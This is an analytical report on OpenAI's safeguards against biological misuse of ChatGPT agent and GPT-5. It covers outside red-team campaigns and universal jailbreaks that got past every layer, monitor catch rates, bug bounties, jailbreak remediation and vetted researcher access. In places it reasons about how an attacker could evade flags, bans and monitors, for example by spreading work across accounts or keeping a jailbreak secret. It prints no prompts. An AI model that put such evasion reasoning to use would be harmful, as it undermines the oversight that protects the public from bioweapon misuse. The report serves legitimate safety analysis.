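OpenAI responds that nobody could have developed the attack unnoticed, because the work would have set off numerous flags and OpenAI would eventually have banned the account. In September, the company reported that UK AISI took a similar view. The institute thought the safeguards had become substantially stronger and that, towards the end of testing, finding a universal attack on the full system took sophisticated techniques and triggered many flags.

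Account bans are a reasonable defence against a lone attacker who has to develop a jailbreak from scratch on one account. They work less well if someone spreads the development over many accounts or gets a finished jailbreak from somebody else, since the flags came mostly from trial and error. UK AISI also did this work with bans switched off, so the claim that a ban would have come in time is inferred from the number of flags, and OpenAI hasn't said how many flags lead to a ban.

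### The other campaigns on gpt-5-thinking

OpenAI reported in the GPT-5 system card that over 400 outside testers spent more than 5,000 hours testing gpt-5-thinking. In August 2025 CyberScoop quoted the same sentence with "more than 9,000 hours", so OpenAI seems to have revised the figure. Both figures include campaigns on violent attacks and prompt injection as well as biology, although OpenAI's September post mentions the 5,000 hours while describing its biological safeguards. The biological campaigns with published hours add up to about 460.

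Two of OpenAI's own campaigns compared gpt-5-thinking with o3. In the first, red teamers who held or were studying for PhDs tried to produce harmful conversations and judged gpt-5-thinking the safer model 60% of the time, with a 95% interval from 53.2% to 66.9%. In the second, they tried to get the highest possible scores on ten rubrics related to biological weapons. The two models had fairly similar scores, though o3 often disclosed slightly more.

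These gains are modest. On the fixed set of red teamers' prompts, gpt-5-thinking gave about half as many unsafe answers as o3. The gap looks narrower when people can adapt their attacks to the model, but this is only weak evidence because the measures differ. A comparison with o3 also can't show that either model was safe enough.

The remaining campaigns looked for jailbreaks:

| Campaign | Effort | What the testers found | What OpenAI said about it |
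|---|---|---|---|
| 19 biology PhDs using the API | About 380 hours over 10 days | 46 possible jailbreaks, 3 with specific and actionable content | The monitor would have blocked all 3 |
| Gray Swan's online arena | 28,367 attempts | 277 high-quality reports, in 6 distinct groups | The monitor would have blocked 58 of 60 sampled examples, and the other 2 were grading errors |
| FAR.AI, using the API | 80 hours over one week | Several partial vulnerabilities and one possible route past the monitoring | The route made the answers substantially worse |

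About half of the 19 biologists had substantial experience of attacking OpenAI's models through the API. OpenAI chose the rest for their background in computational biology, to examine how the API might speed up the use of biological design software. The biologists shared their findings in a group chat. On average, they produced a report about every eight hours, but one of practical use only about every 127 hours.

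Gray Swan, an AI security testing company, runs a platform on which people compete to break models. Its participants succeeded in 0.98% of their attempts. The six distinct groups matter more than this rate because a universal jailbreak only has to be found once. Another result supports OpenAI's case better. The system blocked an average of one in four messages from people trying to jailbreak it, which would make weeks of persistent probing very conspicuous.

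OpenAI relies heavily on its statements that the monitor "would have blocked" what the testers obtained. For Gray Swan, the monitor would have blocked all 58 examples that remain once the two grading errors are removed. If these were independent cases, the monitor's true miss rate would probably be below about 5%. But the original examples came from only six kinds of jailbreak, ten from each, and examples of one kind are likely to succeed or fail together. Counting each kind once, the monitor caught six out of six. A monitor that missed 39% of all such jailbreaks would catch all six about one time in twenty (0.61⁶ ≈ 0.05).

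OpenAI says a prototype of the monitoring was on during its own three campaigns, yet the 19 biologists still received three answers that the final monitor would have blocked. The prototype may have been weaker than the final version, or it may have recorded problems without blocking the answers. If testers could see answers that the final monitor would have blocked, they had less reason to look for ways around it. The results would then be good evidence about casual jailbreaks but weaker evidence about attackers who learn what the monitor blocks and adapt.

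Microsoft's AI Red Team also tested gpt-5-thinking, using more than 70 of the company's experts and nearly a million automated conversations to cover 18 kinds of harm. One was help with biological and other unconventional weapons. The team judged the model safer than o3 in this broad area. It found that tailored attacks over several messages sometimes worked, but took a lot of effort and generally produced content of moderate severity. OpenAI's summary doesn't give a separate result for biology.

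### FAR.AI's own account

FAR.AI described its test of GPT-5 more bluntly than OpenAI did. It wrote in its newsletter *Scaling Our Impact, Accelerating Critical Research* (2025) that the new safeguards were stronger than o3's, but that "we managed to fully bypass all real-time safeguards". According to the newsletter, OpenAI fixed the vulnerability before release. In the system card, OpenAI called the bypass a "potential end-to-end attack" that substantially degraded the quality of the answers, and said FAR.AI had found no jailbreak that evaded every layer and still produced high-quality output.

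OpenAI's and FAR.AI's descriptions can both be true, though they give quite different impressions. An attack can get past all the filters and still leave the model giving poor answers, and the term "real-time safeguards" doesn't cover the account reviews that happen later. FAR.AI doesn't mention the loss of quality, which matters a great deal for a novice who can't correct a bad answer. Its newsletter also asks for donations to expand its red teaming, so it has some reason to stress the attack's success, while OpenAI has reason to play it down.

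OpenAI wrote that it was acting on "some" of the vulnerabilities FAR.AI found and would strengthen the system after release, and that its section on residual risk outlined any it had not addressed. That section lists only general weak points and doesn't identify any vulnerability as one of FAR.AI's, so readers can't tell which were still open when GPT-5 launched. FAR.AI said it planned to publish more after a period of responsible disclosure, a delay that gives the company time to make repairs.

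### What US CAISI did on biology

The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (US CAISI) tested the biological safeguards of ChatGPT agent and GPT-5, but almost nothing about the results is public, and neither system card attributes a specific biological finding to US CAISI. Before ChatGPT agent launched in July, the center had early access to prototypes and, like UK AISI, tried to bypass the safeguards using biological queries that OpenAI supplied. For gpt-5-thinking, it evaluated biological and chemical capabilities as well as the safeguards, under a new agreement that allows testing before and after a release.

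US CAISI's best-known finding about ChatGPT agent concerns computer security, not biology. In July 2025 it discovered two vulnerabilities that could have let a sophisticated attacker take remote control of the computer systems available to the agent in a session and impersonate the user on websites where they had logged in. Its demonstration attack worked about half the time. OpenAI fixed the vulnerabilities within one business day of CAISI's report.

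In the hijacking case, someone else attacks the user, whereas in biological misuse the user is the attacker. A perfect biology filter would not have stopped the hijacking, and fixing the hijacking flaw did not make biological information harder to extract.

Press reports confused some of these details. VentureBeat wrote that 16 PhD researchers had 40 hours to test the agent and discovered seven universal exploits, which combines OpenAI's 16 biologists, FAR.AI's 40 hours and UK AISI's seven attacks. It also listed the biological results with prompt injections, and said that OpenAI had treated the agent as High because of what the red teamers found. OpenAI's stated reason was the gradual rise in capability, not the state of the safeguards. CyberScoop's *Top AI companies have spent months working with US, UK governments* kept the two kinds of testing separate, but it said that OpenAI's engineers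 had at first believed the hijacking flaws were harmless. According to OpenAI's post, it was US CAISI that first believed this and then proved itself wrong.

The governments' own statements add little. *CAISI Works with OpenAI and Anthropic to Promote Secure AI Innovation* (2025), published by NIST, the US standards agency that houses CAISI, mentions only "security issues" and refers readers to the companies' posts. UK AISI's *How we're working with frontier AI developers to improve model security*, published a day after OpenAI's post, confirms that the institute had in-depth access, including to non-public tools and details of the safeguards, but reports no findings. The favourable view of the improved safeguards that OpenAI attributes to UK AISI therefore appears only in OpenAI's account, although the institute did direct readers to it.

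### Time, definitions and dependence on OpenAI

OpenAI expects a real attack to take weeks or months of persistent use, and only UK AISI's testing lasted that long. One person working full time for three months would put in about 500 hours, more than the 19 biologists' combined time on the API and four times FAR.AI's total for both products. The hours aren't directly comparable, because most attackers would be much less skilled than these testers.

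The testers also worked largely within OpenAI's definitions. The two governments used its queries, and the biologists used its rubrics. A fixed set of questions lets testers tell whether a jailbreak is universal and compare one round with the next, and it avoids spreading dangerous questions more widely than necessary. But such a test can only show whether the system blocks what OpenAI has decided to block. If the policy allowed something dangerous, an answer containing it would count as a pass. This affected the results, because OpenAI decided that its policy allowed some of the 16 biologists' highest-scoring submissions.

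UK AISI has kept finding attacks on later systems. In February 2026 it announced an automated technique that generates universal jailbreaks against what it called the best-defended systems. Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation* reports that the institute also found a universal jailbreak for GPT-5.5's cybersecurity safeguards, which worked on every malicious query OpenAI provided. That test wasn't about biology, but it suggests that skilled testers can usually get past safeguards with enough time and access. In *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard*, FAR.AI writes that the models that do well in its rankings "held against the specific attacks we ran", and that an attacker with real expertise could probably find many more.

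All of this testing was voluntary. OpenAI decided what access to give and wrote most of the public record. NTI praised the extensive outside red teaming as a practice for other developers to copy, and few companies had disclosed this much about failed safeguards. *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (Axios, May 2026) reported that US CAISI's agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic were continuing on renegotiated terms, and that the centre would also test models from Google, Microsoft and xAI.

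It is sensible to keep the details of the attacks secret, since they would help future attackers. That reason doesn't apply to the number of hours UK AISI's experts needed to find a new universal jailbreak after OpenAI's last fix, which would be the most informative figure about the safeguards' strength.

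## The bio bug bounties and the repair of jailbreaks after launch

OpenAI accepted that someone might find a new universal jailbreak after ChatGPT agent and GPT-5 were in public use. It therefore offered prizes to outside researchers who could find one first, and assigned a team to fix any jailbreaks that turned up. In both system cards, OpenAI cites these measures as part of its case that the remaining risk is small enough to accept. By November 2026, it did not appear to have published any results from the prizes.

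### Why the prize is for a universal jailbreak

OpenAI's threat model assumes that an attacker needs help for weeks or months, and a universal jailbreak would work throughout. The attacker could ask about unforeseen problems as they arose, such as why a particular batch failed. OpenAI calls preventing such jailbreaks "the core area of focus" of its work on this risk.

To check that a jailbreak is universal, OpenAI has researchers use one strategy to get through a fixed series of questions, which it calls a "ladder". A longer ladder is a stricter test. If a strategy works on half of all forbidden questions, and success on one question is independent of success on another, it would clear five questions in a single run about 3% of the time and ten questions about 0.1% of the time (0.5¹⁰). A strategy that works on 95% of questions would clear ten about 60% of the time. Researchers can presumably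 try more than once, which gives a weak strategy better odds than this.

### The bounties for ChatGPT agent and GPT-5

OpenAI announced the first bounty on 17 July 2025, the day it released ChatGPT agent. According to OpenAI's *Agent bio bug bounty* (2025), the first person to find a single prompt that got the model to answer all ten biological and chemical safety questions from a clean chat would earn $25,000. The first team to get all ten answers using several prompts would earn $10,000, and OpenAI might pay smaller sums for partial success.

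Only people OpenAI invited or accepted could take part in the programme, though OpenAI called it "public" in the agent's system card. It invited vetted biology red teamers and took applications from people with experience in AI red teaming, security, or chemical and biological risk. Applicants had to describe their track record and submit a 150-word plan. Everyone accepted had to sign a non-disclosure agreement covering prompts, the model's answers, findings and communications. Testing began on 29 July, 12 days after the agent's release.

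For GPT-5, OpenAI took applications from 25 August to 15 September and started testing on 16 September, 40 days after the model's release. The prizes were unchanged and there were again ten questions, but OpenAI's *GPT‑5 bio bug bounty* (2025) added that the prompt must work "without prompting moderation".

"Prompting" here seems to mean "setting off". OpenAI didn't explain the addition, but some of UK AISI's jailbreaks had got past gpt-5-thinking's training and still set off the monitor. Under the July wording, a researcher could have argued that such a jailbreak deserved the prize if the answers reached the screen, but the new wording rules that out.

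The stricter rule also better matches what the company needs to know. OpenAI's defence against a persistent attacker depends on flags that lead to a ban, so the most dangerous jailbreak is one that raises no flags. However, a researcher may not be able to tell whether an attempt qualifies, because OpenAI could flag a conversation without blocking it.

OpenAI also did not specify which GPT-5 model it meant by "GPT‑5 only." If the router sent the questions to gpt-5-main, for which OpenAI listed no biology filters, a researcher might have had to defeat only the model's training. OpenAI may have specified the model in its instructions to accepted researchers.

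### The programme in 2026

OpenAI narrowed the challenge for GPT-5.5 in April 2026. The *GPT-5.5 Bio Bounty Program* (2026) covered the model only in Codex Desktop, the desktop version of OpenAI's coding tool, cut the questions from ten to five, and dropped the $10,000 prize for using several prompts. Testing ran from 28 April to 27 July, according to heise's *OpenAI launches bug bounty program for biosafety*.

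On 9 July, OpenAI (2026) turned the bounty into a continuing private programme, starting with GPT-5.6, and doubled the top reward to $50,000. The higher reward also applied to GPT-5.5 until its testing period ended. Researchers could now apply at any time.

| Model | Testing | Challenge | Top reward | For several prompts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT agent | From 29 July 2025 | Ten biological and chemical questions | $25,000 | $10,000 |
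| GPT-5 | From 16 September 2025 | Ten such questions, without setting off moderation | $25,000 | $10,000 |
| GPT-5.5, in Codex Desktop | 28 April to 27 July 2026 | Five biological questions, without setting off moderation | $25,000, then $50,000 | None listed |
| GPT-5.6 and later models | From July 2026 | A set challenge on biosafety, length not stated | $50,000 | None listed |

NDTV's *OpenAI Doubles Bounty Reward To $50,000 In Safety Push* dates the start of the programme to GPT-5.5, but it was already nine months old by then.

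The 2025 bounties included questions on both biology and chemistry, and were among the few announced tests of OpenAI's safeguards against chemical weapons. The published terms for 2026 mention only biosafety.

### How OpenAI repairs a jailbreak

OpenAI calls its repair process the rapid remediation protocol. As described in the agent's system card, it works roughly like this:

1. A jailbreak reaches OpenAI through the bounty, through staff watching social media and other outside sites, or through signs of a jailbreak in the biology questions that ordinary users send.
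2. The remediation team checks that it can reproduce the jailbreak.
3. The team confirms that OpenAI's systems really missed the attack.
4. The team patches the automated filters, and updates the content policy and safety tests if they had a gap.
5. The team decides whether the model itself needs retraining.
6. In routine safety reviews, the team goes back over all the vulnerabilities and their fixes.

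Step 3 establishes whether one layer failed or the whole system did. If the model gave a dangerous answer but the monitor blocked it, the repair can wait for the next round of training. If the answer reached the attacker, OpenAI has to fix the problem quickly, and changing a filter is usually faster than retraining a model.

A quick patch may teach a classifier to recognise the reported prompt but not variations on it. That may be why UK AISI could still beat the safeguards after OpenAI had patched the institute's earlier attacks. Adding each jailbreak to the safety tests, as in step 4, helps stop it from working again, but the team still has to guess what the next one will look like.

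The protocol fits the threat model well when OpenAI hears about a jailbreak early, which matters much more than repairing it fast. If OpenAI learns of each jailbreak after two days and repairs it in five, each one lasts a week, and an attacker who needs 90 days of help would need about 13 in a row. But if the attacker keeps a jailbreak secret and OpenAI takes 60 days to notice it in its traffic, the same five-day repair leaves 65 days of use, or 72% of the time needed.

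Even a week with a working jailbreak could help an attacker a lot, because they could ask every question they can think of and save the answers. They couldn't ask about failures that had not yet happened, and OpenAI's assumption about prolonged use is strongest there.

OpenAI has published no target for how quickly the team must act, and no record of how quickly it has acted on a biological jailbreak. The only repair time it has given is for the security flaws that US CAISI found. On biology, OpenAI wrote that its staff met UK AISI about once a week between May and August 2025 and built special test configurations in response to what the institute found. Because those testers reported everything to OpenAI, this is little evidence of how the team would handle a jailbreak that first appeared on an obscure forum.

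NTI included ongoing monitoring and rapid response among the practices from the July launch that other developers could copy. The design seems sensible, though outsiders can judge little beyond it.

### No published winners

OpenAI doesn't appear to have announced a prize, a confirmed jailbreak or a finding from any of the bounties, and no researcher seems to have claimed one publicly. Even if someone had succeeded, the public probably wouldn't know, because the confidentiality terms bar winners from describing their jailbreaks and OpenAI has little reason to advertise them.

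The public silence is weak evidence about whether anyone cleared a full challenge. A rough calculation starts with an even chance that someone did. It puts the chance of silence at 90% if someone succeeded and 80% if nobody did, since OpenAI might have mentioned an unbeaten record. Given the silence, the probability that someone succeeded is then 0.45 / (0.45 + 0.40), or about 53%. These inputs are guesses, but silence would barely change the estimate under any inputs that make it about equally likely in both cases.

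In July 2026, OpenAI raised the reward for GPT-5.5 while testing was still under way. In April it had offered the prize only for the first universal jailbreak. Raising it would have had little point if someone had already won, so the increase weakly suggests that nobody had claimed the prize in the first ten weeks. But the July announcement doesn't repeat that limit, so OpenAI may have begun paying for more than one jailbreak.

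If nobody won, how much that shows about the safeguards depends on how hard people tried. OpenAI hasn't said how many researchers it accepted or how long they worked. If twenty experts each spent a month on the challenge and failed, that would be strong evidence for the safeguards, but it would mean almost nothing if twenty people had each spent only an afternoon.

### Are the terms too restrictive?

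OpenAI has stronger reasons for secrecy here than for an ordinary software bug. Anyone can copy a working universal jailbreak, and it may still work on another company's model after OpenAI has blocked it. A complete submission also contains the model's answers to the forbidden questions. Even the questions could help an attacker, because they show which problems OpenAI's experts consider difficult.

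The non-disclosure agreement goes further than these reasons require. In computer security, researchers commonly keep a flaw secret until the company has repaired it and then publish, as FAR.AI said it would do after testing GPT-5. The published bounty terms include no date after which researchers can publish, though the agreement itself may. The terms also cover findings and communications, so a researcher whose claim OpenAI rejected might be unable to say so or to ask others to check the decision. These restrictions are a drawback for academics, who depend on publishing, particularly if they win nothing.

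Limiting entry to selected applicants also has a practical justification. OpenAI bans people who persistently seek dangerous biological content, and an open contest would let any real attacker claim to be taking part. Vetting limits who ends up with the answers, too. But the people best at breaking models may be hobbyists with no affiliation or record in biosecurity, whom vetting is likely to miss. A rejected applicant who finds a jailbreak anyway can't win a prize for reporting it and has signed nothing that would prevent them from posting it. OpenAI is more willing to let anyone take part when the findings are less dangerous. heise noted that a month before the GPT-5.5 bounty, the company had started a bounty, open to anyone, for leaks of user data.

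The reward looks small for the work involved. At $100 an hour, $25,000 pays for 250 hours of work, but a one-in-five chance of winning it justifies only 50. The 19 biologists who attacked GPT-5 before launch spent about 380 hours without success against the final monitor. By November 2026, OpenAI's separate bounty for security flaws paid up to $172,000 for exceptional critical findings (Pogorelec, 2026, *OpenAI raises top bug bounty payout to $172,000 with bonuses*).

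However, biosecurity specialists may take part because they care about the problem, and OpenAI also hires red teamers directly, so the bounty isn't its only way to pay for their time. But OpenAI presumably wasn't satisfied with $25,000 either, since it doubled the sum.

The narrow scope is probably the most serious weakness. The main prize is for one prompt that works from a clean chat, but an attacker could use several prompts, build up to a request over a long conversation, or spread the work across accounts. Someone with five prompts that each unlock a fifth of what they need is nearly as dangerous as someone with a single universal prompt. The $10,000 prize at least partly covered that case until OpenAI removed it. A researcher who finds such a set can now receive only a discretionary award from OpenAI.

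OpenAI could answer some of these objections without revealing any prompts. For its campaigns before GPT-5's launch, it published the number of attempts or hours, the number of reports, and how many of them the monitor would have stopped. Publishing the same figures for the bounties, along with how long the remediation team took to close each confirmed jailbreak, would show whether the protection OpenAI relies on after launch works.

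## Vetted access for life-science researchers

OpenAI tuned its biology filters to catch as much dangerous content as possible, so they also block some legitimate research. In June 2025 the company said it was working on a way to give vetted institutions access to more helpful models. GPT-Rosalind, the first such model it announced with named users, came out in April 2026, nine months after ChatGPT agent.

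### What the safeguards cost biologists

The 16 biologists who red-teamed ChatGPT agent before its launch were looking for dangerous answers, but they also flagged 25 cases of needless caution to OpenAI. These cases can't show how often the model is too cautious, because the biologists weren't sampling ordinary questions. Their training did, however, make them well placed to recognise harmless biology.

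The restrictions mostly hinder researchers who do laboratory work. In June 2025, OpenAI gave virology experiments, immunology and genetic engineering as examples of dual-use requests. It considered step-by-step laboratory instructions and troubleshooting advice especially risky. Scientists need such advice when an experiment fails, but those who mainly want papers summarised lose very little.

The best measurements come from two OpenAI products that share the same weights. In October 2026, OpenAI released GPT-Rosalind-6 to approved organisations only. According to Infobae's *OpenAI lanzó una IA para biología que responde más consultas de riesgo* (2026), it is GPT-6 Astra without any extra training, and OpenAI changed only what it will answer and who may use it. On the tacit-knowledge questions, Astra refused 29.2% and answered 63.3% correctly, while GPT-Rosalind-6 refused 9.4% and answered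 78.3% correctly. The restricted version therefore answered about 20 more of every 100 questions, and apparently got about 15 of those right.

These questions are about making biological threats, so OpenAI wants the public model to refuse many of them. Astra refused at least 15% of the questions on TroubleshootingBench, which is probably closer to what a laboratory would experience. Neither figure measures how often working scientists go without an answer. A virologist might be refused every day and a plant biologist almost never, and some scientists will have stopped asking.

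### The plan in 2025

In its June post, OpenAI said it was developing rules to give vetted institutions access to "maximally helpful models" for partnerships on diagnostics, treatments and new testing methods.

By July, the plan was a little more modest. In the agent's system card, OpenAI described a "less restricted version" for vetted customers doing beneficial work in areas such as biodefense and the life sciences. OpenAI would assess applicants' biosafety and security controls and their intended use of the model. Approved customers would get detailed answers to dual-use questions, but OpenAI would still block help with weaponization, and its usage policies would still apply. A vaccine researcher could therefore get practical advice on a strain that grows poorly, but not on evading DNA-synthesis screening.

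OpenAI's help page *Life Science Research Special Access Program* explained how to apply and acknowledged that the company's standard safeguards "can create high friction for some researchers". Only selected institutions that already had a service agreement with OpenAI could join, so an ordinary ChatGPT subscription was not enough. Eligible institutions had to ask their account representative for an application.

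OpenAI did not say on that page when the programme would open or how many institutions, if any, it had admitted. It said it was still building the programme, so it is unclear whether any institution got access this way before GPT-Rosalind.

### What opened, and to whom

OpenAI widened access in stages during 2026:

| Date | What OpenAI offered | Who could apply |
|---|---|---|
| April | GPT-Rosalind, as a research preview | Enterprise customers in the US |
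| May | Rosalind Biodefense, with access paid for by OpenAI | Developers of defensive tools, worldwide |
| May | Government access to GPT-Rosalind | Selected US and allied public-health and biodefense bodies |
| June | GPT-Rosalind-5.5 | Eligible organisations worldwide, some without an Enterprise account |
| September | End of the preview, with published prices from October | Eligible organisations worldwide |
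| October | GPT-Rosalind-6 | A limited set of organisations already approved for the higher of two tiers |

The conditions for access in April resembled those of 2025. In *Introducing GPT-Rosalind for life sciences research* (2026), OpenAI required legitimate research with a clear public benefit, controls against misuse, and a secure environment in which only approved people could use the model. The 2025 plan named biosafety controls, while the April announcement refers more generally to "safety oversight". The Decoder reported that usage didn't count against customers' credits during the preview.

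The first customers included the drug companies Amgen and Moderna, the laboratory supplier Thermo Fisher Scientific and the Allen Institute, a research institute. In June, OpenAI added the drug company Novo Nordisk in *Introducing new capabilities to GPT-Rosalind*. It named four more partners in *Strengthening societal resilience with Rosalind Biodefense*: the DNA-order screener Fourth Eon Biosecurity, Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory, the Johns Hopkins Applied Physics Laboratory, and CEPI, a coalition that funds vaccines against epidemics. The announcements name nine organisations but give no total, though OpenAI wrote in April that there were others.

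In June OpenAI made vetted access the first of five parts of a plan, *Biodefense in the Intelligence Age* (2026). The other four cover medical countermeasures, early warning, diagnostics and response, and measuring the results. OpenAI promised to extend access to national laboratories, academic groups and non-profits, and reserved the right to narrow or withdraw it.

GPT-Rosalind-5.5 differed from the product OpenAI had promised in 2025. OpenAI gave GPT-5.5 further training on life-science data and, according to the *GPT-Rosalind-5.5 System Card* (2026), trained it not to refuse sophisticated biology. GPT-Rosalind-6 is much closer to what OpenAI promised, since it is the ordinary model with looser limits.

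The promise to keep blocking weaponization also changed. For GPT-Rosalind-5.5, OpenAI switched off the monitors that block answers in real time. The model's training still made it refuse malicious requests, and OpenAI could review suspicious activity afterwards. For ChatGPT agent, training alone had failed on about 12% of the red teamers' hardest prompts, although those included dual-use questions that GPT-Rosalind-5.5 is meant to answer. OpenAI called vetted access the "primary safeguard" for GPT-Rosalind-5.5.

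GPT-Rosalind-6 refused 9.4% of the tacit-knowledge questions, up from 1.8% for GPT-Rosalind-5.5, Infobae reports. Customers approved for the newer model can still choose the older one.

### How a virology group would apply

Suppose a group at a US university studies how a respiratory virus enters human cells, and its cultures keep failing. The university has no Enterprise agreement with OpenAI. On its help page *GPT-Rosalind for life sciences research*, as it stood in November 2026, OpenAI sends such a group to the Rosalind Academic Plan. Combined with the checks in the June system card, the process looks roughly like this:

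1. The head of the laboratory checks whether the group already has an application in progress. Approval for another department doesn't carry over, and neither a ChatGPT Edu subscription nor a university email address is enough.
2. The head, or someone they designate, applies through the Academic Plan, which has its own eligibility and verification rules. Organisations on the main route have to verify themselves, describe their research and intended use, and choose how OpenAI will handle their data. The academic form presumably asks for much the same.
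3. OpenAI judges whether the applicant has a legitimate mission, a credible use, suitable governance and the ability to control access. For applicants outside government, it also runs business and compliance checks.
4. OpenAI decides which of two tiers the applicant qualifies for. Discovery covers everyday work such as reading literature, interpreting protocols and planning experiments, and has stricter monitoring. Research is for "frontier biological work" and includes GPT-Rosalind-6.
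5. If OpenAI approves the group, its head controls which members can use the model.
6. OpenAI monitors use and can ask for information, restrict access or end it.

Steps 3 and 4 decide the outcome, and they are the least public. On its help page, OpenAI doesn't explain who reviews applications, whether the reviewers are biologists, what evidence of biosafety they want, how long they take or what share they accept. It also doesn't explain what a laboratory must show to get Research instead of Discovery. This matters to a virology group because the lower tier probably restricts the practical advice it needs. OpenAI tells applicants with questions about a decision to follow the instructions in the notice, but the page describes no appeal.

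An accepted group receives free seats but no API access. OpenAI's data protections for Enterprise customers don't automatically apply, which could be a problem for unpublished results.

Part of the group's work might also be off limits. OpenAI's biodefense plan excludes help with dangerous gain-of-function research, which a US executive order defines as certain experiments that give a pathogen new or stronger abilities. The exclusion covers both designing and troubleshooting these experiments. A project on why some variants enter cells more easily could be allowed or excluded, depending on whether the group only compares existing variants or makes new ones.

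### Benefits to medicine and defence

The general argument for vetted access is that people who develop vaccines, tests and screening tools need the same knowledge as an attacker. If OpenAI withholds that knowledge from everyone, their work slows too, and an attacker may still get it from another model.

The clearest example is Fourth Eon, which builds systems that catch dangerous DNA orders and presumably has to think about how someone would disguise an order to test them. OpenAI's 2025 rules classed help with disguising orders as weaponization, which would have stayed blocked even for approved customers. The 2026 wording, under which the model refuses "malicious" requests, seems to leave more room for a company with a good reason to ask. OpenAI hasn't explained how the model distinguishes malicious requests from legitimate ones.

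There was still little evidence of benefit in 2026. The partners OpenAI quoted in May were "excited to test" the model or were examining how it could help, and none reported a result. OpenAI's own tests show modest gains from the specialised training. GPT-Rosalind-5.5 scored 63.2% on questions about real laboratory protocols, against 55.8% for GPT-5.5, and 27.5% on medicinal chemistry, against 25.1%. For many scientists, then, the ordinary model was nearly as good, and access would have mattered most to those whose questions it refused.

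### Insiders and stolen accounts

Vetting greatly reduces the number of people who can reach the less restricted model. OpenAI says more than 900 million people use ChatGPT or its other tools each week. If a hypothetical 10,000 people had access to GPT-Rosalind, they would be about one in 90,000 of those users.

The risk doesn't shrink by the same factor, because approved users are more capable than most of the people vetting keeps out. They have training, a laboratory and a way to buy materials. A malicious scientist among them would fit OpenAI's second threat pathway, in which an expert might need only a few answers to finish making a known threat.

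Unusual requests are easier to spot from vetted customers than from the public, because OpenAI knows who the customer is and what it has approved them to do. A vaccine company that suddenly asks about something unrelated stands out. But monitoring works less well against an insider whose project already involves a dangerous virus, because they can ask most of what they need without departing from the approved purpose. Their employer is better placed to notice, and OpenAI requires customers to run their own controls against insiders.

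Stolen accounts are a more ordinary problem. If each account has a 1% chance of being stolen in a year, an organisation with 40 users has about a 33% chance of losing at least one (1 − 0.99⁴⁰), compared with about 10% for one with ten users. Most thieves would have no interest in biology, and good sign-in security could make the real rate much lower. Still, the risk grows with the number of users, which supports OpenAI's rule that customers must limit access to people who need it and remove those who no longer do.

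### Who gets left out

The conditions favour large organisations. A drug company already has administrators, compliance staff and access controls. A five-person laboratory has to set these up or rely on its university. The Academic Plan helps with that, but it covers only laboratories at US universities.

A similar virology group in Kenya or Belgium would have to apply as an organisation under a Business or Enterprise agreement, or show that its work fits Rosalind Biodefense, which accepts applicants worldwide and pays for their access. A group doing basic research with no direct defensive use may fit neither route. It would have only the tools that OpenAI offers to everyone, such as Rosalind Workbench, a research workspace that runs without the restricted model, and these don't help when the ordinary model refuses to answer.

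Some of this inequality is hard to avoid. OpenAI can check a US university more easily than a small institute in a country where it has no staff, and a careless approval could do serious damage. But good laboratories in places with frequent outbreaks are among those with the most to gain from access, so a slow, expensive check by someone local might be worthwhile there.

### A company as judge of legitimate science

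OpenAI decides which uses of the model are credible, and a refusal may put a laboratory at a disadvantage. Companies that make DNA already screen their customers' orders, so private control over access to dangerous things isn't new in biology. Somebody has to decide who gets access, and only OpenAI can see how people use its models.

A more specific objection is that OpenAI sells access to the organisations it vets, so it has a reason to approve large customers and little reason to spend time on a laboratory that pays nothing. Its 2025 terms required applicants to have an existing service agreement. The free academic seats and sponsored biodefense access reduce this concern, but OpenAI also chooses who gets those. It could answer much of the objection by publishing how many organisations apply and how many it accepts, by type and country.

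OpenAI sets part of the boundary using the US government's definition of dangerous gain-of-function research. This makes the exclusion less arbitrary, but it also requires foreign laboratories to follow American policy. A government could go further and license users itself. That would take the decision away from a company with a commercial interest, but might be slower. Some scientists would rather act earlier, on the data used to train the models. More than 100 have called for tighter controls on sensitive biological data, according to Axios' *OpenAI launches new AI model for life sciences research* (2026).

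In July 2025, OpenAI listed vetted access among its remaining risks and called that risk minimal, but it had not yet introduced the programme. By June 2026, it was relying on vetting as the main protection for GPT-Rosalind-5.5. OpenAI had brought in experts to attack its filters before earlier launches, but it describes no comparable test of the vetting in that model's system card, such as having testers apply under a false identity.

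## How critics and biosecurity experts responded

Few specialists who commented on the July 2025 designation objected to OpenAI acting before it had proof. They argued more about whether it should have acted sooner and whether a company should make this kind of decision. Others doubted that chatbots add much to the danger.

### Approval, with open questions

The warmest response came from the Nuclear Threat Initiative (NTI). In *ChatGPT Agent Setting Industry Leading Example for Biosecurity Safeguards*, Nikki Teran, a senior technical consultant on NTI's biosecurity team, presented OpenAI's approach as a model for other developers. She particularly approved of OpenAI treating the agent as High without definitive evidence, because she considered such caution essential with a new technology. She also praised the detail in the system card and OpenAI's biodefense summit that month.

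Teran listed several questions that she thought would decide whether the approach worked:

- How well would OpenAI's sorting of biological content, which she compared to a traffic light, hold up against jailbreaks?
- How would the special-access programme balance research needs against security, and how would OpenAI vet applicants?
- How quickly could OpenAI detect a malicious user and step in?

She thought the last question might be the most important. More than a year later, OpenAI had not fully answered any of them. UK AISI found a way past every layer before GPT-5 launched. OpenAI opened vetted access without explaining how it judges applicants, and it has published no detection times.

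Teran judged the design from OpenAI's own documents and was a little generous to it. She treated it as a research finding that an attacker would probably need weeks or months of repeated requests, but OpenAI had only inferred this from a simulated attack.

AI Lab Watch gave a more qualified endorsement. It pointed out that OpenAI's case for safety now depended on its safeguards, and judged the training and the monitor moderately robust. It rated the work on par with Google DeepMind's and Anthropic's and ahead of every other AI company's, though it considered Anthropic better in other ways. This ranking does not show that the safeguards were good enough, since the field as a whole could be weak.

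AI Lab Watch also wasn't especially worried about this risk. It expected more danger from stolen weights and from models that pursue goals of their own, and thought misuse through a company's own service was relatively easy to solve. It examined the biology claims closely mainly to check whether OpenAI was telling the truth and meeting its own standards.

Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a newsletter about AI, was very happy with the decision and especially with the reasoning. He thought a developer should switch on safeguards when it might need them, without waiting for proof. He was frustrated by people who conclude that a precaution was a mistake whenever nothing goes wrong afterwards. But he didn't expect this approach to be enough for later, more capable models.

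### Relying on companies' goodwill

The newsletter Transformer approved of OpenAI's precautions but was alarmed that they were optional. Its article *OpenAI hits the biorisk alarm with Agent*, published the day after ChatGPT agent launched, expressed concern that AI systems might soon present a serious biological risk without safeguards, and that the public was "relying on the good graces of AI companies" to apply them.

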